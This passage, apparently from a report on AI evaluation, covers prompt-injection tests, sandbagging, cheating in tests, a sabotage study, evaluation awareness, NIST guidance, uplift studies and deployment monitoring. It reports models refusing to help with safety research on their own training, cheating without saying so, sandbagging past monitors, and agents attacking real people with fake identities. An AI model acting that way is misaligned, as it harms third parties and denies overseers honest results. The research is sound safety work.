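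Developers have reported improvements too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so some of the improvement may again be due to attacks transferring poorly to a new model.

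### Models that underperform or cheat

*Early lessons* raised the possibility that someone could manipulate a system to fail tests. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, even if nobody has manipulated it. Sandbagging could cause evaluators to miss a dangerous ability.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. To see whether any did so unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. AISI found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

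This check could only catch a model that wrote down its intention, and later work on cheating suggests that models often don't. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, looked for actions in the institute's hacking tests that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

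OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This shows that the model can sandbag undetected, but it is not evidence that the model sandbags on its own.

### The sabotage study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. The study covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

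A second model ran each scenario, playing the user and making up the output of the tools that the tested model called. If the tested model refused or remarked that it might be in a test, the second model could rewind the conversation and try another approach. Some scenarios involved safety research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and others involved ordinary work such as improving its maths. The researchers also varied the type of work, whether it would change the tested model itself, and whether the model was working alone. Every scenario gave the tested model opportunities to do the job badly on purpose.

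The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that the researchers read was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, objecting to its aims, its scope or their involvement in their own training. These refusals could slow the research, but they were open, so staff would know that the work had not been done.

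The researchers call this initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm. *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI's earlier summary of the Claude results, says that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success.

### Evaluation awareness

A test that finds no problems is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes that harder to assume. O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness* how this ability could let a model hide what it can do or appear more cooperative than it is.

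Suppose a model would sabotage a share *s* of real tasks but recognises a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see sabotage in *s* × (1 − *r*) of their runs. If they see none in 500 runs, they can be about 95% confident that this rate is below 0.6% (three divided by the number of runs). If the model never recognises a test, the same limit applies to *s*. If it recognises 90% of tests, *s* could be as high as 6%. If it recognises all of them, the 500 clean runs put no upper limit on *s*.

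Souly and colleagues could not measure *r* directly, but collected two kinds of evidence about it. The first was how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures could be too low, because a model may not write down a suspicion, or too high, because models often mentioned the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

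For the second kind of evidence, the researchers showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test. One transcript in each pair came from real coding work at the UK institute. When the other was a simulation of similar work, the best model was right only 62% of the time, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But the models reliably identified the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were sensitive. The researchers say this may be partly unavoidable. It would matter less if a model were just as likely to mistake real tasks of the same kind for tests, since it would then probably behave the same way in tests and in real work.

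The problem was greater with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test it for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

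Evaluation awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret, so a failure in these tests is weaker evidence than a successful jailbreak. The UK institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

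Results also depend on the scenario. In a test by OpenAI, Astra never attacked planted targets outside its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. Yet the AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests seem to rank the models in opposite orders, so neither measures well a model's general tendency to stay within bounds.

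Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had real internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

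The conditions were unusual. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters, and faulty instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but AISI had not specifically told them to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional test.

A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a test can still do real harm if that belief is wrong. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

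## Evidence from users and real deployments

Hacking exercises, question sets and jailbreak attempts leave out the people who use a model after its release. NIST raised this problem in July 2024 in NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The framework dates from January 2023 and gives organisations a way to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI. Both documents are voluntary. NIST staff and guest researchers wrote AI 600-1 with help from a public working group, which concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure.

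AI 600-1 covers twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of personal data, environmental costs and copyright infringement. NIST chose risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. That choice has dated quickly, because the list omits AI agents acting outside their instructions, and two years later agents in one of the UK institute's exercises took unsanctioned actions against real people.

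By June 2026 NIST was revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, the parent framework of AI 600-1, according to the framework's web page. The page still listed AI 600-1, and no replacement had appeared by December.

### Why NIST doubts tests done in advance

People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, including things its developer never thought of. NIST says this makes some risks unknown, so nobody can write a test for them. Other risks are known but hard to estimate. NIST defines a risk by how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and both depend on who is using the system and for what. For example, a false statement about a patient's history would do far more harm in a hospital than in a quiz.

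NIST also says the tests available before deployment may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. It gives the example of exams designed for humans, such as professional licensing exams. These exams cover only a small part of what a doctor or lawyer needs to know, but they work because people who can answer the questions usually have the other skills as well. A language model may not, so passing is weaker evidence that it can do the job. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's answer, and real users word their requests in many more ways than a test covers.

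This argument concerns what could go wrong, and NIST does not estimate how far test results and real use diverge. It has since said more about where they are likely to diverge most. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which treats benchmarks as suitable for structured, stable tasks and weaker for tasks that change or involve people.

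AI 600-1 recommends adding "structured public feedback", which takes several forms. Participatory methods, such as focus groups, small user studies and surveys, are the least formal, and organisations mostly use them early in development. They can reveal problems the developer had not thought to test for. In field testing, people use the system in conditions similar to those where it will be deployed, and researchers study how they interpret the output and what they do next. With enough participants, a field test can estimate how often a problem would occur in real use, which a set of prompts written by experts cannot do.

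Red teaming is the remedy closest to what the institutes already do. The UK institute relies mainly on specialists, while NIST also suggests recruiting members of the public, who bring different experiences and are more effective in large groups. Experts can then check or rewrite the public's prompts. NIST says that the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise and background, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

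### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried several of these methods together in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) and published the results in November as NIST AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025). Outside teams submitted chatbot applications for up to three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip. The tasks were harmless stand-ins. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

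Each application could go through three types of test. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed list of prompts, three to eight per task. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for as long as they liked to get information they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire. One question was how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, which gives some indication of whether a bad answer would have had consequences.

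Seven annotators judged 508 conversations. NIST combined their judgements with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The table gives NIST's example scores for validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application did what its task required.

| Type of test | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
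| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. The differences within a column are more informative. A scored worst in red teaming, B in field testing and C on the fixed prompts. The fixed prompts alone would have made A look almost free of problems and C look much worse than it did in the field test. C's eight prompts included a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better" and another for a coeliac patient, so its poor score on them may partly reflect how awkward they were.

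The overall score in each column is the highest of the three scores above it. This is a cautious rule, but it means a few badly chosen prompts can determine an application's result.

Field testers gave Application B 0, the best possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers, but 5.00 on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. It may have avoided spoilers by withholding harmless information as well, which NIST also counts as breaking the rules. If the questionnaire had covered only spoilers, Application B would have received a perfect score.

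The pilot also shows how much the results depend on the annotators. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times before calibration, so 29% of the clear answers were yes. Another 111 answers were "unable to determine". In the calibrated set, there were 49 yeses and 218 noes, so 18% were yes.

NIST has not yet worked out how to include measurement uncertainty in the scores, so a gap like the one between A's 2.88 and 2.36 may not reflect a real difference. It is also unclear how well the stand-ins work. Someone trying to extract a plot twist has less at stake than someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon, and will probably give up sooner.

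### Uplift studies

A field test shows what people do with an AI system but not what they would have done without it. An uplift study adds that comparison by randomly assigning participants to work with the AI system or with only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference in success larger than chance would produce is probably due to the AI.

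Both joint reports from 2024 call for such studies once a model reaches expert scores. At that point, a question set can add little evidence about the danger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly outscored experts on questions about DNA sequences, but this did not show whether it could help a novice complete an experiment they would otherwise fail. The novice might not know what to ask, might not notice a wrong answer, or might lack the manual skill to follow a correct one.

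In AI 600-1, NIST reported that early studies, up to mid-2024, had found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. It added that making a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. A model that explains things well could therefore greatly help an attacker who lacks information, but may make little difference to one who lacks access to a laboratory.

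Those findings apply to the models of their time. In the UK institute's later tests of laboratory advice, the best systems far outscored experts. Those tests do not measure uplift either, but they are a good reason not to assume that the 2024 result still holds.

Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 20% of people succeed with a search engine and 35% succeed with an AI system, and each group has 50 people. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 50), or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 32 points, so the study could not distinguish a very large effect from no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 135 people in each group.

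Difficult tasks require even more participants. If the AI doubled the success rate from 2% to 4%, the same calculation gives more than 1,100 people per group. Researchers can instead measure progress on separate steps, where success is more common, but they then have to assume that help with the steps improves performance on the whole task. A small study that reports "no significant uplift" is only weakly reassuring unless its confidence interval also excludes an effect large enough to worry about.

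AI also changes faster than most things studied in randomised trials. By the time a study ends, the model may be out of date, and the control group's search engine may have gained AI features. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies and found methodological difficulties at every stage. The emerging solutions they document include standard task libraries, which would make studies easier to compare, and infrastructure for tracking versions.

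Official guidance is only now arriving. On 24 November 2026 the US institute asked for comments by 22 February on a draft, NIST SP 2400-801, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The need for guidance goes beyond uplift studies, since NIST has noted elsewhere that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline.

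### Monitoring after release

Once a model is public, its developer and the organisations that deploy it can observe real use directly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), written for the US institute by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), describes how well this works. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories.

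| Category | Question | One of the main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to check outputs against |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little understanding of what users intend and how they behave |
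| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors. Because the report records what experts said and wrote, it can identify gaps but cannot show how often they cause monitoring to fail.

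A basic problem with evidence from real use is that, unlike in a test, nobody has written down the right answers in advance. The person asking often doesn't know the answer, and finding it may be slow, expensive or impossible. That makes it hard to notice when a system is getting worse, or when people have started asking questions unlike those it was tested on.

It is also hard to infer users' motives from logs. A student and a poisoner could ask the same question about a toxin, and Anthropic's monitoring tool Clio cannot definitively determine which of them asked it. Asking users directly has limits too. One workshop participant warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

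Monitoring should have its greatest advantage over testing with rare harms, because real use is so extensive, but these harms are still hard to find. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and an automated monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations to find the harmful ones, which costs money and intrudes on users' privacy. Removing personal details to protect users also removes information the reviewer may need.

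Some use goes unmonitored. Employees use personal accounts at work, and developers cannot easily track open-weight models after people download them. Public incident databases are also biased, because what gets into them depends heavily on news coverage. They are poorly suited to recording harm that is spread across thousands of people and too slight to notice in any one of them.

A deployed model might behave well only while it believes someone is monitoring it, which is similar to evaluation awareness in testing. If a company monitored everything and could recognise all bad behaviour, such a model would have to behave well all the time. In practice, the danger comes from unmonitored use and from bad behaviour that the monitor cannot recognise.

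NIST still supports monitoring. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. In May it held a workshop on handling AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The resulting report, which NIST announced in November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities as future work, the same areas in which Rao and colleagues had found gaps.

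### Two starting points

The UK institute tests for severe harms and asks developers for the access it needs to do so. AI 600-1 focuses instead on the setting in which an organisation will use a system, and leaves the testing to that organisation. NIST AI 200-2, an August 2026 draft, takes the same approach as AI 600-1 and offers organisations a four-stage method for building assessments suited to their own needs.

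The difference is partly one of purpose, because AI 600-1 is general guidance for anyone who builds or uses generative AI. But the US institute's own tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 looked much like the UK institute's. The US institute also produced NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring, which a member of the UK institute reviewed.

Government institutes and the organisations that deploy models can each collect information that the other needs. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot can find out whether its doctors trust wrong answers, but it cannot remove the model's safeguards to test what the model can do without them. A government institute that can remove the safeguards can measure dangerous abilities, but it does not see the hospital's patients or procedures. Developers often don't see them either. According to one of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, a developer does not know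 how people use its model unless the organisation deploying it monitors that use or passes on what its customers report. Privacy law and commercial contracts can prevent the organisation from doing so, and companies have little incentive to report incidents that would embarrass them.
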